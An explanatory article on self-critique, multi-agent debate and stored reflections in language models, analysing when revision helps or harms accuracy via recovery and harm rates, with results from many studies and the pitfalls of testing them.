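# Self-critique, multi-agent debate and stored memory in AI systems, and when to use each

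## What the three techniques do and how they are tested

Self-critique, multi-agent debate and stored memory are three ways to improve a language model's output by adding steps around the model. In self-critique, the model comments on its own output and revises it. In multi-agent debate, several instances of a model read and criticise one another's answers. With stored memory, the system keeps notes from earlier attempts and gives them to the model on later ones. Each method can correct a wrong answer, but it can also lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Researchers proposed these methods between 2018 and 2023 for answering questions and for training and supervising models.

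A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes probabilities for the possible next tokens, and the software picks one with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how much. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs, and each of these is called a sampled answer. Computation grows with the number of tokens the model reads and writes, and companies that sell access to models mostly charge by the token. Every technique here uses extra tokens, so its value depends on how it compares with simpler methods that use the same number.

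The obvious simpler method is majority voting, which takes the most common of several independent answers to a question. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it for step-by-step reasoning, and voting within a single model is still called self-consistency. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with one chain of reasoning and 74.4% with a vote over 40, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, at least two of three independent answers are right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4%. A model that is right only 30% of the time can still reach the right answer by voting if its wrong answers vary enough. More votes help only on questions where the right answer is the model's most common one, although *The Hitchhiker's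 Guide to Agentic AI* describes accuracy as rising steadily with the number of votes. When a wrong answer is the most common, more votes make it more likely to win.

### One bug, followed through each technique

Suppose the task is to write a function that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the model produces this:

```
def total(n):
    result = 0
    for i in range(n):
        result += i
    return result
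```

In Python, `range(n)` stops at n − 1, so `total(5)` returns 10 when it should return 15.

In self-critique, the system sends the task and the draft back to the model with an instruction to look for problems. The model may correctly comment that "the loop leaves out n". The system then sends the task, the draft and the comment in another call, and the model returns a revised program with `range(n + 1)`. The comment could just as well be that the code looks fine, or it could object to something harmless and lead the model to break a program that worked. Researchers call this process intrinsic self-correction if nothing enters the loop except the model's own text. If someone runs `total(5)` and pastes in the result, the model has external feedback. The verifier is the final check on whether to accept the program, and can be a test suite, a person or another model.

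There are two kinds of debate, one for reaching an answer and one for helping a judge. In the first, three instances of the model might write the function separately, two of them correctly and one with the bug. The system then shows each instance the other two programs and asks for an updated answer. After a round or two, it takes the version they have settled on. In the second, one debater defends the buggy draft and its opponent attacks it. The opponent only needs to point to n = 5, because even a judge who has never programmed can add up five numbers, compare the result with 10, and give a verdict.

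Stored memory is most useful when the model works as an agent. An agent writes commands, such as to run a file or search the web, and a surrounding program carries them out and returns the results as text. The agent's trajectory is the record of what it did and observed during one task. Here, the agent runs the draft and a test fails. The model uses that trajectory to write a lesson, perhaps "range() excludes its upper limit, so check the last value of a loop". The system saves the lesson and adds it to the prompt for the next attempt, or for a later task that involves looping over twelve months. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change. The system would reuse a bad lesson, such as "always add 1 to the limit", just as reliably.

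### Where the techniques came from

Debate for a judge is the oldest of these. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train systems on questions too hard for a human to judge directly. In their zero-sum game, two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a human picks the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They called that claim empirical, and their only experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two agents competed by revealing a total of six pixels to a weak classifier, which raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

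The familiar form of self-critique goes back to *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which used one model with separate prompts for drafting, feedback and revision. It repeated the last two steps up to four times, without any training. The average gain across seven tasks was about 20 percentage points, much of it on loosely defined jobs such as making a dialogue reply more engaging. On mathematics, GPT-4 rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The method rests on the hope that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them, as the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts it. This is reasonable for the bug above, where one sum exposes the fault, but models often fail to correct their own reasoning when nobody supplies such a check.

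Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, turned debate into a way of reaching an answer. They mostly ran three copies of ChatGPT for two rounds. In one example, about a chest of gems, one agent got 225 by trial and error and another correctly computed 595. After reading both solutions, the first agent changed its answer to 560, which was still wrong, and a round later to 595. On sums with six two-digit numbers, debate scored 81.8%, against 67.0% for a single answer. The hope is that independent errors cancel. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same intuition for voting, that many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer while wrong ones tend to fail in different places. But copies of one model share their training, so they may well share blind spots, and they are no longer independent once they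 have read one another's answers.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known origin of stored lessons. After a failed attempt, its agent writes a short reflection, keeps it (usually one to three at a time) and tries the same task again. In a simulated household, an agent asked to examine a mug under a desk lamp picked up the mug first and got stuck. It wrote that it should have looked for the lamp first, and that the lamp was on desk 1. The next attempt succeeded. On HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, the method reached 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. Shinn and colleagues hoped to show that a system can learn from trial and error without the expense of retraining. Much later work has tried to apply such lessons to new tasks.

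### Models that already check themselves

The models of early 2023 rarely went back over their work. Reasoning models, which became common after OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write out long working before the final answer, much of it checking. DeepSeek-R1 often writes "wait" or "alternatively" when it starts to reconsider, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this behaviour arises during reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that a program can verify, and needs no critique loop around the model. That account may overstate the role of reinforcement learning, because *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found the same self-checking phrases in the base model before any such training. It also found that answers containing more of these phrases were not necessarily more accurate.

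*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the built-in checking achieves in eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. It counted everything after the first candidate answer in each response as reflection. Over 90% of the reflections only confirmed the answer already given, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

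An added round of self-critique comes on top of all this, and simple bookkeeping shows why it has less to work with. Call the share of wrong answers that a revision makes right the recovery rate, r, and the share of right answers that it makes wrong the harm rate, h. If a is the accuracy before revision, then, as Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, sets out,

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h.

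One of his cases is Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which first answered 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K questions correctly. A second pass repaired 27 of the 99 wrong answers and broke 31 of the 1,220 right ones. The recovery rate was about ten times the harm rate, 27% against 2.5%, and the model still ended four answers worse off. (About half of the initial reasoning traces hit a token limit, so this is not the model at full stretch.)

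Harder questions leave more to fix, but models still gain little from revising their answers on their own. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used checklists to score answers to 1,000 difficult problems, including law essays and university entrance questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro started at 31.3% and GPT-5 at 29.1%. Over five turns without guidance, the commercial reasoning models' scores changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 points. When the prompt named the checklist items that an answer had missed, most of the large models passed 90% by the fifth turn. The models could make the corrections but did not know which ones were needed. These were the leading models of 2025, and newer ones may find more of their own mistakes.

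### Three traps in testing

Many early successes were partly due to how researchers measured them. The most serious mistake is using the correct answer to decide when to revise. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated earlier experiments in which the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the key. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K. When the model had to decide without the key whether to revise, it fell to 74.7% after two rounds. Stopping at a match makes the harm rate zero by construction, because right answers are never revised, and it gives every wrong answer a second try. On multiple-choice questions, that greatly improves the score even of a model that guesses at random. The question-answering test in Shinn and colleagues had this flaw, since the agent learned between attempts whether it had matched the reference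 answer. Their programming test avoided it because the agent wrote its own unit tests, which it could also do in real use.

A comparison can also mislead when one method gets less computation than the other. Du and colleagues compared debate with a vote, but debate produced nine answers per question (three agents, each answering once at the start and once in each of two rounds) and the vote used only three. An equal-budget comparison allows both methods the same amount of computation. When Huang and colleagues gave the vote nine answers too, it beat debate by 88.2% to 83.0%. Debate still used more computation, because the agents also had to read each other's answers. *ThinkTwice* (2026) controls for computation carefully. Every method starts from the same number of attempts, only the final version of each attempt counts, and the method with stored reflections gets a single retry so that its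 computation stays close to that of the others.

The baseline can get less information, as well as less computation, than the technique it is compared with. In one *Self-Refine* task, the model had to write a text using a long list of given words, and the feedback prompt explained this requirement better than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues moved the explanation into the original prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

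The remaining trap is a test on which the model already scores near 100%, which leaves little room to measure improvement. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) finds strong models at or near the ceiling on a large part of GSM8K, and Lee and colleagues note the same problem on the also popular MATH-500. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 95.5% on a sample of 200 questions. That leaves nine wrong answers, and its two-point gain with the answer key amounts to four questions. Some answers marked wrong may not be errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that, on several test sets, faults in the benchmark accounted for three quarters or more of the mistakes checked by hand. A critic that changes such an answer to match the key makes the answer worse.

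### Why so many tests use small open models

Avoiding these traps is expensive because a fair test needs many answers per question, several competing methods run at the same budget, and enough questions to distinguish real differences from chance. To save money, Huang and colleagues tested most of their models on 200 or fewer questions per dataset. Small models with public weights are cheap to run in bulk and still get many standard questions wrong, which leaves room for improvement. They also let researchers fix the exact model version and read the probability of each token, which Zhang used to measure confidence across 29 open models. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) trained even smaller models because they make very large numbers of experiments practical.

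Results from small models may not carry over to the models people use, and they can either overstate or understate a technique's benefit. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding an explicit critique step helped the weakest model most. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 55.6% to 58.0% on MATH500 and from 27.5% to 32.5% on a set of competition problems, where a larger model in the same family gained 2.5 points. Testing only Qwen2.5-1.5B would therefore overstate the benefit. Small models can also be too weak to use the help they are given. *Reflexion* did nothing for the open model starchat-beta, which scored 26% on HumanEval with and without it. With full guidance in *RefineBench*, Llama-3.1-8B gained 28.7 points over five turns and Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7. Zhang tested models of up to 123 billion parameters and left out the commercial frontier models. He does not claim that his rates transfer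 to other models or tasks, and he advises anyone who deploys revision to take new measurements.

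## A model revising its own answer

A model can revise an answer in two steps or in three. In the two-step protocol, the model answers the question in the first call. In the second, it receives the question, its answer and an instruction to check that answer, and returns a final version. Zhang used this protocol in his audit of open models. By default, he asked the model for a quick double-check and added, "Don't change the answer unless contradicted by the question."

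The three-step protocol adds a call for a written critique between the first answer and the revision, as in the earlier example of the faulty program. Huang and colleagues used this protocol, so one round of revision took three calls and two rounds took five. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) used both protocols. On one set of reasoning tasks, its critique prompt tells the model not to assume that the answer is right or wrong, to list only demonstrable errors, and to write "No errors found" if there are none. The extra call produces a critique that people can read, but it also puts any mistaken objection into the prompt for the final answer.

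The software around the model also affects the result. In one variant, Zhang had the model write either KEEP, or CHANGE and a new answer, and a program then applied the decision. OLMo-3-7B ended with the same 533 right answers, out of 1,319 on GSM8K, that it had started with. It wrote KEEP 869 times, but in another 432 cases the program kept the old answer by default, so the unchanged score does not show that the model checked every answer and found nothing to correct.

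### Finding an error and fixing it

To revise well, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the mistake and correct it. With the faulty function that adds the numbers from 1 to n, it would have to notice that the totals are wrong, identify `range(n)` as the mistake and replace it with `range(n + 1)`. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tried to study these abilities separately on 500 of the longer GSM8K problems. Li asked each of three models whether its own wrong solutions were correct. GPT-3.5 called 82% of its wrong solutions incorrect, DeepSeek-Chat 57% and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%.

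These detection rates are hard to interpret because Li asked only about wrong solutions, so a model that called everything incorrect would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5 may tend to call solutions wrong, and Li doesn't report how often it rejected its right answers. Detection also had little relation to repair. When Li asked for a revision, GPT-3.5 repaired 27% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku 29%. Li's explanation for Claude 3 Haiku is that a model given its old solution can work through the problem again and reach the right answer without identifying a mistake.

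Li asked each model to locate the wrong step and put its reply into the revision prompt as a hint. With the hint, GPT-3.5 repaired 26 of 168 errors, down from 45 without it, and Claude 3 Haiku repaired 19 of 148, down from 43. The hints probably hurt because they often pointed to the wrong step, but Li did not score them. DeepSeek-Chat's repairs rose from 5 to 8 out of 30, although Li claims in the abstract that hints hurt all three models.

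Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence that locating errors is the weak point, and they state their result in their title, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*. Zhang draws the lesson that being able to correct a located error does not imply being able to find it. Kamoi and colleagues reached a similar view after surveying work up to May 2024, and identified the writing of feedback as the bottleneck. The checklist experiment of Lee and colleagues also fits this view, since models fixed most of their omissions once the prompt listed them. Models can also fail to correct a known error, but usually they don't find the error at all.

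### The break-even accuracy

Revision can preserve a right answer or make it wrong, and it can fix a wrong answer or leave it wrong. Following *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Zhang treats preserving right answers and fixing wrong ones as different abilities, since a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

With a as the accuracy of the first answers, r as the recovery rate and h as the harm rate, revision changes accuracy by (1 − a) × r − a × h. It breaks even when (1 − a) × r = a × h. Moving the terms that contain a to one side gives r = a × (r + h), so

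break-even accuracy = r / (r + h).

If the accuracy of the first answers, a, is above the break-even accuracy, one more revision is expected to do net harm. The expected change in accuracy is (r + h) × (break-even accuracy − a), so the loss grows as a rises past the break-even point.

Two of Zhang's cases have the same recovery rate but opposite results. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B started with 230 right answers out of 1,319, or 17.4%. It spoiled 44 of those and repaired 381 of the 1,089 wrong ones, for a harm rate of 19% and a recovery rate of 35%. The break-even accuracy at those rates is about 65%, far above where the model started, and it gained 25.5 points. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B started with 2,921 right answers out of 3,270, or 89.3%. It spoiled 159 of those and repaired 122 of the 349 wrong ones, for a harm rate of 5% and a recovery rate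 of 35%. The break-even accuracy is then about 87%, below where the model started, and it lost 1.1 points.

The larger model changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still fell because it started with so many right answers. At the same revision rates, the smaller model would have lost about 13 points if it had started at 89.3% accuracy, and the larger model would have gained about 28 points if it had started at 17.4%.

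The break-even accuracy depends only on the ratio of harm to recovery. If revision repairs wrong answers at ten times the rate it spoils right ones, the break-even is 10/11, or 91%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had roughly this ratio, and its starting score of 92.5% on GSM8K was just too high for revision to help. GPT-4 scored 95.5% in the tests of Huang and colleagues. Even if revision had repaired half its errors, spoiling more than about 2.4% of its right answers would have lowered its score.

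On yes/no questions, changing a wrong answer always makes it right. A model that changes answers at random therefore has equal recovery and harm rates, and breaks even at 50% initial accuracy. Most models start well above that, so they gain only if they change wrong answers much more often than right ones. Recovery is harder on arithmetic problems, because a model can reject a wrong number and replace it with another wrong number.

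The break-even depends on the model, the prompt and the set of questions. Harder questions lower a, but they may lower r as well. Both r and h can also change on a second revision. The formula gives equal weight to spoiled and repaired answers, which is wrong for many uses. If a spoiled answer is λ times as bad as a repaired one is good, the break-even becomes r / (r + λh). With λ = 2, Llama-3.1-70B's break-even on BoolQ falls from 87% to 76%. Zhang's general formula includes this weight, but he used λ = 1 in all his comparisons.

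### Revision in 29 open models

Zhang's audit covers 82 combinations of model and task. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of them, a little under half: 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of stated correlations. He could recheck only two of the 82 against item-by-item records, so individual scores should be treated with some caution.

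The BoolQ losses are what we would expect from the formula. The models scored between 78% and 91% before revision, and the largest gain was 1.7 points. Twelve of the 20 losses were under one point, but Qwen2.5-7B fell from 80.8% to 72.3% and Phi-4-reasoning from 84.1% to 74.5%. Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5%. That is far below the 50% expected from guessing, which probably means that many revised answers were in a form the scoring program could not read (Zhang counts these as wrong) or that the model reversed most of its answers.

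Revision can lower accuracy even when a model starts with a low score. On GSM8K, gemma-3-12b fell from 17.8% to 5.8% and Qwen3-4B from 10.2% to 3.9%. In both cases, revision turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, so the break-even accuracy was even lower than the starting score.

Corr2Cause had some of the largest gains. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7%, and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs) rose from 66.6% to 77.8%. But a model could gain a lot on this task just by answering "no" more often, without finding a single mistake in its reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B all started at exactly 84.77%, which suggests that they gave the same answer, presumably "no", to nearly every question. Zhang's revision prompt could encourage more "no" answers, because it instructs the model to check whether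 the statements really support the hypothesis and to correct an answer that the premise does not justify. The four outcomes alone are not enough to distinguish this shift from real correction, so a tester would also need to compare the numbers of yes and no answers before and after revision.

Zhang tested how the wording of a revision prompt affected the accuracy of 11 models on BoolQ. He held their first answers fixed and tried five revision instructions. One was neutral, two pressed the model with increasing force to keep its answer, and two pressed it to switch. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least under the neutral one. With stronger pressure to switch, the number of correct answers made wrong rose more than the number of wrong answers corrected. These averages have no error margins, so small differences between the prompts mean little.

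Huang and colleagues had found that wording had less predictable effects. Llama-2-70B started at 62% on GSM8K and 64% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. After a prompt that asked it to verify its answer and explain, it scored 58% on GSM8K and 24% on CommonSenseQA. After a prompt that told it the answer could be either correct or incorrect and asked for serious problems, it scored 43.5% and 37.5%. The first prompt did less damage than the second on GSM8K but more on CommonSenseQA. Each sample had only 200 questions, but these gaps are too large for sample size to explain. Anyone who writes a revision prompt therefore needs to test it on the task in question, preferably by measuring r and h rather than the final score alone.

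### Tasks where checking is easy

Stav and colleagues chose tasks on which revision had a reasonable chance of working. Their clearest case is SAT, a type of logic puzzle made up of clauses such as "x17 is true or x18 is false". The model has to give every variable a value so that all the clauses hold. One puzzle in their set has 19 variables and 40 clauses. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the clauses.

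Five models tried 234 such puzzles, and all five scored higher after revising their answers. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 60.7% to 82.9%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%, DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. The models rarely replaced a right answer with a wrong one, because a correct solution passes every check that the model carries out properly. A short program could do the same check without error, so in practice there would be little reason to use a model for it. The result is still evidence that intrinsic self-correction can improve answers when it is clear exactly what to check.

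The gains were smaller and less consistent on other benchmarks. All five models gained between 1.4 and 11.7 points on the open-answer questions in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of 23 kinds of reasoning task. On its multiple-choice questions, two models improved significantly and two got slightly worse. All five improved on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but only two of those gains were statistically significant.

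Stav and colleagues give each outcome as a share of all questions, which makes the harm look smaller than it is when few answers were right to begin with. Converting their figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 into recovery and harm rates gives a better comparison.

| Task | First accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even | Revised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT puzzles | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 100% | 93.6% |
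| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, open answers | 28.8% | 14% | 24% | 37% | 31.9% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34% | 34.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 14% | 13.5% |

In the last row, Claude Haiku 4.5 started with 22 right answers out of 200, then changed 17 of them to wrong answers and corrected 22 others, for a net gain of five. If a model ignored its first answer and answered again with accuracy b, its recovery rate would be b and its harm rate 1 − b, and these figures are fairly close to that pattern. The gain may therefore come mostly from having a second try. If so, a vote over several fresh answers would be the obvious alternative, but Stav and colleagues did not test one.

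The comparison between tasks also has a flaw. SAT used the two-step protocol, while BIG-Bench Extra Hard and Humanity's Last Exam used the three-step one, so the difference in harm could come partly from the protocol. A comparison within BIG-Bench Extra Hard avoids this problem. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated how easy it was to check an answer in each of the 23 sub-tasks, and these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from revision (1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly). Revision raised scores by an average of 16.2 points on zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who owns what, and lowered them by 4.3 points on film recommendations. Starting accuracy had almost no correlation with the gain (0.05). This is consistent with the formula, since r and h can differ enough between tasks to outweigh the effect of a.

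Some of the improvement probably came from better instructions. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the first prompt called the model "a precise short-answer engine" or asked for a single letter, while the revision prompt allowed it to think step by step. The SAT revision prompt included an instruction to go through the clauses one by one, which the first prompt lacked. Stav and colleagues checked that their revision prompts added no new facts about the task, but suggestions about how to work can also help. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the first prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning, the gains were modest.

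Stav and colleagues also tested word games, where an answer can be better or worse without being simply right or wrong. In their version of Codenames, the model sees three target words and three decoys and gives a one-word clue, and a second copy of the model guesses the targets. Each correct guess earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. Although the revision prompt told the clue-giver to keep a good clue unchanged, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 98.7% of its clues, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Frequent changes are not always bad, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and improved significantly. But when a model changes almost every answer, the revision step no longer separates answers worth keeping from those worth replacing, and they sensibly treat such a rate as a sign that the prompt or the task needs adjusting.

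### Why published results disagree

The best-known results from 2023 and 2024 are negative. When Huang and colleagues tested self-correction without an answer key, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on GSM8K after one round. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA, which they attribute to the wrong options, many of which look relevant enough that a model may switch to them when asked to reconsider. They argue more generally that a model's first answer to a well-written prompt should already be its best. Asking for criticism changes the prompt without adding information about the problem, so it can lead the model away from that answer. The SAT results show that this argument can fail when a model checks solutions more reliably than it finds them.

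Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable demonstration that prompting alone lets models correct themselves in general tasks, except in tasks with unusually helpful properties, such as answers that split into parts the model can check one at a time. SAT fits that description closely. They also set a stricter test than most authors had used. A fair experiment must start from the best initial response the model can produce with all the information and tools available at the revision stage.

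*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 correction methods on seven datasets, using a benchmark called CorrectBench, and reports mostly positive results. Averaged over several models, *Self-Refine* gained 22.1 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, 8.2 on the algebra problems of AQUA and 5.3 on GSM8K. But *Reflexion* without tools lost 18.8 points on GSM8K and 16.1 on CommonSenseQA. Tie and colleagues sampled about 100 questions per dataset and give no error bars for these averages, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

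The results conflict less when similar methods are compared. Huang and colleagues adapted their prompts for GSM8K and CommonSenseQA from RCI, a method that tells the model to find problems in its answer and then improve it. In CorrectBench, RCI gained 0.5 points on GSM8K and lost 3.7 on CommonSenseQA. These results are much milder than those for GPT-3.5, but they hardly contradict Huang and colleagues.

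Starting accuracy explains much of the remaining variation in results. Tie and colleagues measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired and spoiled answers under Chain-of-Verification, a method in which the model writes questions to test its answer and then answers them. It repaired 31.6% of wrong answers and spoiled 8.1% of right ones on GPQA's science questions, compared with 36.0% and 8.0% on AQUA's algebra problems. Both pairs of rates give a break-even starting accuracy near 80%. The model's first answers were 32.3% correct on GPQA and 81.3% correct on AQUA, so the formula gives a gain of about 19 points on GPQA and practically none on AQUA. Testing the method on only one of these benchmarks would therefore give a misleading picture of its usefulness.

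The protocol itself can create much of the room for improvement. The average first score on GPQA in CorrectBench was 18.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B got 7.5%. Guessing would give 25% if the questions had their usual four options. Scores that low suggest that many first answers were incomplete or in the wrong format, which a second pass can fix without better reasoning. On GSM8K, telling the model to think step by step in a single pass raised the score by 5.5 points over the plain prompt, slightly more than *Self-Refine* did. On GPQA, the same instruction lowered the score by 2 points, so it cannot explain the gains there.

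The same problem affects Llama-3.1-8B, the most impressive case in Zhang's audit. Before revision, it scored 17.4% on GSM8K in his tests and 81.6% in those of Tie and colleagues. Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.7% and 90.2%. Both sets of tests used the same questions or a sample of them, so the gap must come from the prompts, the limits on answer length or the way answers were read. A starting score of 81.6% is well above the 65% break-even that Zhang's counts imply. If Llama-3.1-8B started there and still corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates, its gain of 25.5 points would become a loss of about 9. Those rates would probably change too, since a better first prompt would leave fewer easy errors to correct, but that change would hardly favour revision. A large gain from a very low starting score is a reason to improve the first prompt before adding a second pass.

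### Whether stronger models make deeper errors

Li proposes a different reason why revision helps strong models less. In this account, strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem or choosing the wrong method, and revision doesn't fix these. Weaker models make more arithmetic slips, which they can fix. If that were true in general, recovery rates would fall as models improved, and revision would lose value faster than it would from rising accuracy alone.

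The evidence that stronger models repair a smaller share of their own errors is thin. DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest of the three models Li tested at 94% accuracy, repaired 5 of its 30 errors (17%), while GPT-3.5 repaired 27% and Claude 3 Haiku 29%. Three more repairs would have put DeepSeek-Chat level with GPT-3.5, and its 95% confidence interval, 6% to 35%, includes both other rates. Two of the three models were already old when Li published.

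The models themselves sorted the errors into types, and no human checked the results. They classified 62% of GPT-3.5's errors as calculation mistakes, compared with 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's. But a model that cannot reliably find its mistakes is a poor judge of their type. DeepSeek-Chat's percentages (44%, 33% and 22%) also cannot be shares of all 30 errors, though they would fit a total of 9, 18 or 27.

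Stav and colleagues' results on newer models give mixed support at best to Li's pattern. On SAT, stronger models recovered from more of their errors. Mistral Large, the weakest, corrected about 50% of its wrong answers, DeepSeek V3.1 68% and Claude Haiku 4.5 74%, while Gemini 3 Pro corrected the few it had. The results on the open-answer part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard are closer to Li's, with Gemini 3 Pro correcting 9% and the other four models between 14% and 24%. On the multiple-choice part, Gemini 3 Pro corrected 25%, about twice the rate of Mistral Large. A strong model may well be left with errors it cannot detect, especially on tasks where it has no clear way to check its answers, but a user cannot predict from its accuracy alone how many it will correct.

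## Feedback from tests, tools and separate critics

When a model reconsiders an answer on its own, it has only the information that produced the answer. A test result adds new information because it depends on what the program does rather than what the model predicts it will do. In a code-and-test loop, software runs the model's draft against a set of tests. For the faulty function that adds the numbers from 1 to n, a test might show that `total(5)` returned 10 instead of 15. The software adds that result to the prompt, the model writes a new version, and the tests run again. This repeats until all the tests pass or the attempts run out.

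The test report should raise the recovery rate, since it shows that the program has a mistake and gives an input that exposes it. The loop also leaves passing programs unchanged, so it breaks few correct ones.

Tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. If the only test were `total(0)`, the faulty draft would pass, because the right answer is 0 and a loop that never runs also returns 0. Tests that the model writes itself can also repeat its misunderstanding of the task. A model that took "from 1 to n" to stop before n could write the faulty function along with a test that expects 10. The faulty function would then pass the test, and a correct one would fail. Running the code shows what the program does, but judging whether it is correct also requires knowing what the user wanted.

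*CRITIC* (Gou et al., 2023) uses several outside tools, including a search engine for factual questions. The model drafts an answer, searches for evidence about it, writes a critique based on the results and then revises. If a draft dates a treaty to 1921, for instance, a search on the treaty's name might turn up a page that gives 1922. But a search helps only with claims the model looks up. The page may be wrong or describe a different treaty, and even if all the dates in a draft are right, the conclusion drawn from them can still be wrong.

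An exact check can miss important flaws in a draft. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) used a program to check whether drafts followed simple instructions, such as including a given word. In one case, an edit added the required name to a limerick and passed the check, but the model that had written the limerick rejected the edit because it broke the rhyme scheme.

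Users can say what they wanted, which a test or a search may not reveal. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had a large and a small model improve flawed answers with and without user feedback. On 1,000 naturalistic examples, feedback raised the share of cases in which the large model resolved the issue from 70% to 89%, and the small model's share from 26% to 53%. The paper concludes that smaller models benefit far more. The small model did gain more percentage points (27 against 19), but feedback removed about 63% of the large model's failures and only 36% of the small one's.

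### When correct feedback fails

A model can fail to improve its output because the feedback is poor or because the model cannot act on good feedback. Jiang, Liu and colleagues separated these causes in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) by choosing writing tasks in which a program can list every fault. The exact-length tasks required the model to write a set number of words and keep certain phrases. For these tasks, the feedback gave the current and target word counts, the number of words to add or delete, and any missing phrase. The lexical tasks required particular words, sometimes in particular positions. The compositional tasks combined a sentence count with forbidden words or limits on sentence length.

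Each of 19 models attempted 480 cases of each kind, with up to eight revisions per case. A case counted as a success if one draft met every requirement.

| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.1% | 42.9% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% |
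| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Average of all 19 | 42.2% | 47.3% | 77.1% |

These figures include first drafts that needed no revision, so they partly measure how well each model meets the requirements on its first attempt. To isolate revision, Jiang and colleagues gave pairs of models the same drafts in 240 cases that required an exact length. Llama 3.1 8B brought 85.4% of GLM-4 9B's drafts to the target length, while GLM-4 9B did so for only 8.3% of them. Llama also did better with the other models' drafts than with its own.

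Another experiment kept the text fixed, varied only the target length, and recorded a single edit. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged for every request from deleting 10 words to adding 20. Qwen3 32B could delete too many words when given feedback to shorten the text and add too few when given feedback to lengthen it. Larger Qwen3 models were not consistently more accurate.

Failing models also tended to repeat themselves. In 84.8% of the failed exact-length runs, the model returned at least one complete draft identical to an earlier one. Jiang and colleagues tested whether the conversation history caused this by deleting earlier drafts and feedback from the prompt, while keeping the current draft and its fault report. The models then tried something new more often, but most of the new attempts failed too. Llama 3.1 8B became 42 percentage points more likely to stop repeating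 itself at the next step, but its final success rate rose by only 11 points, to 21.7%. For GLM-4 9B, the increases were 49 and 5 points.

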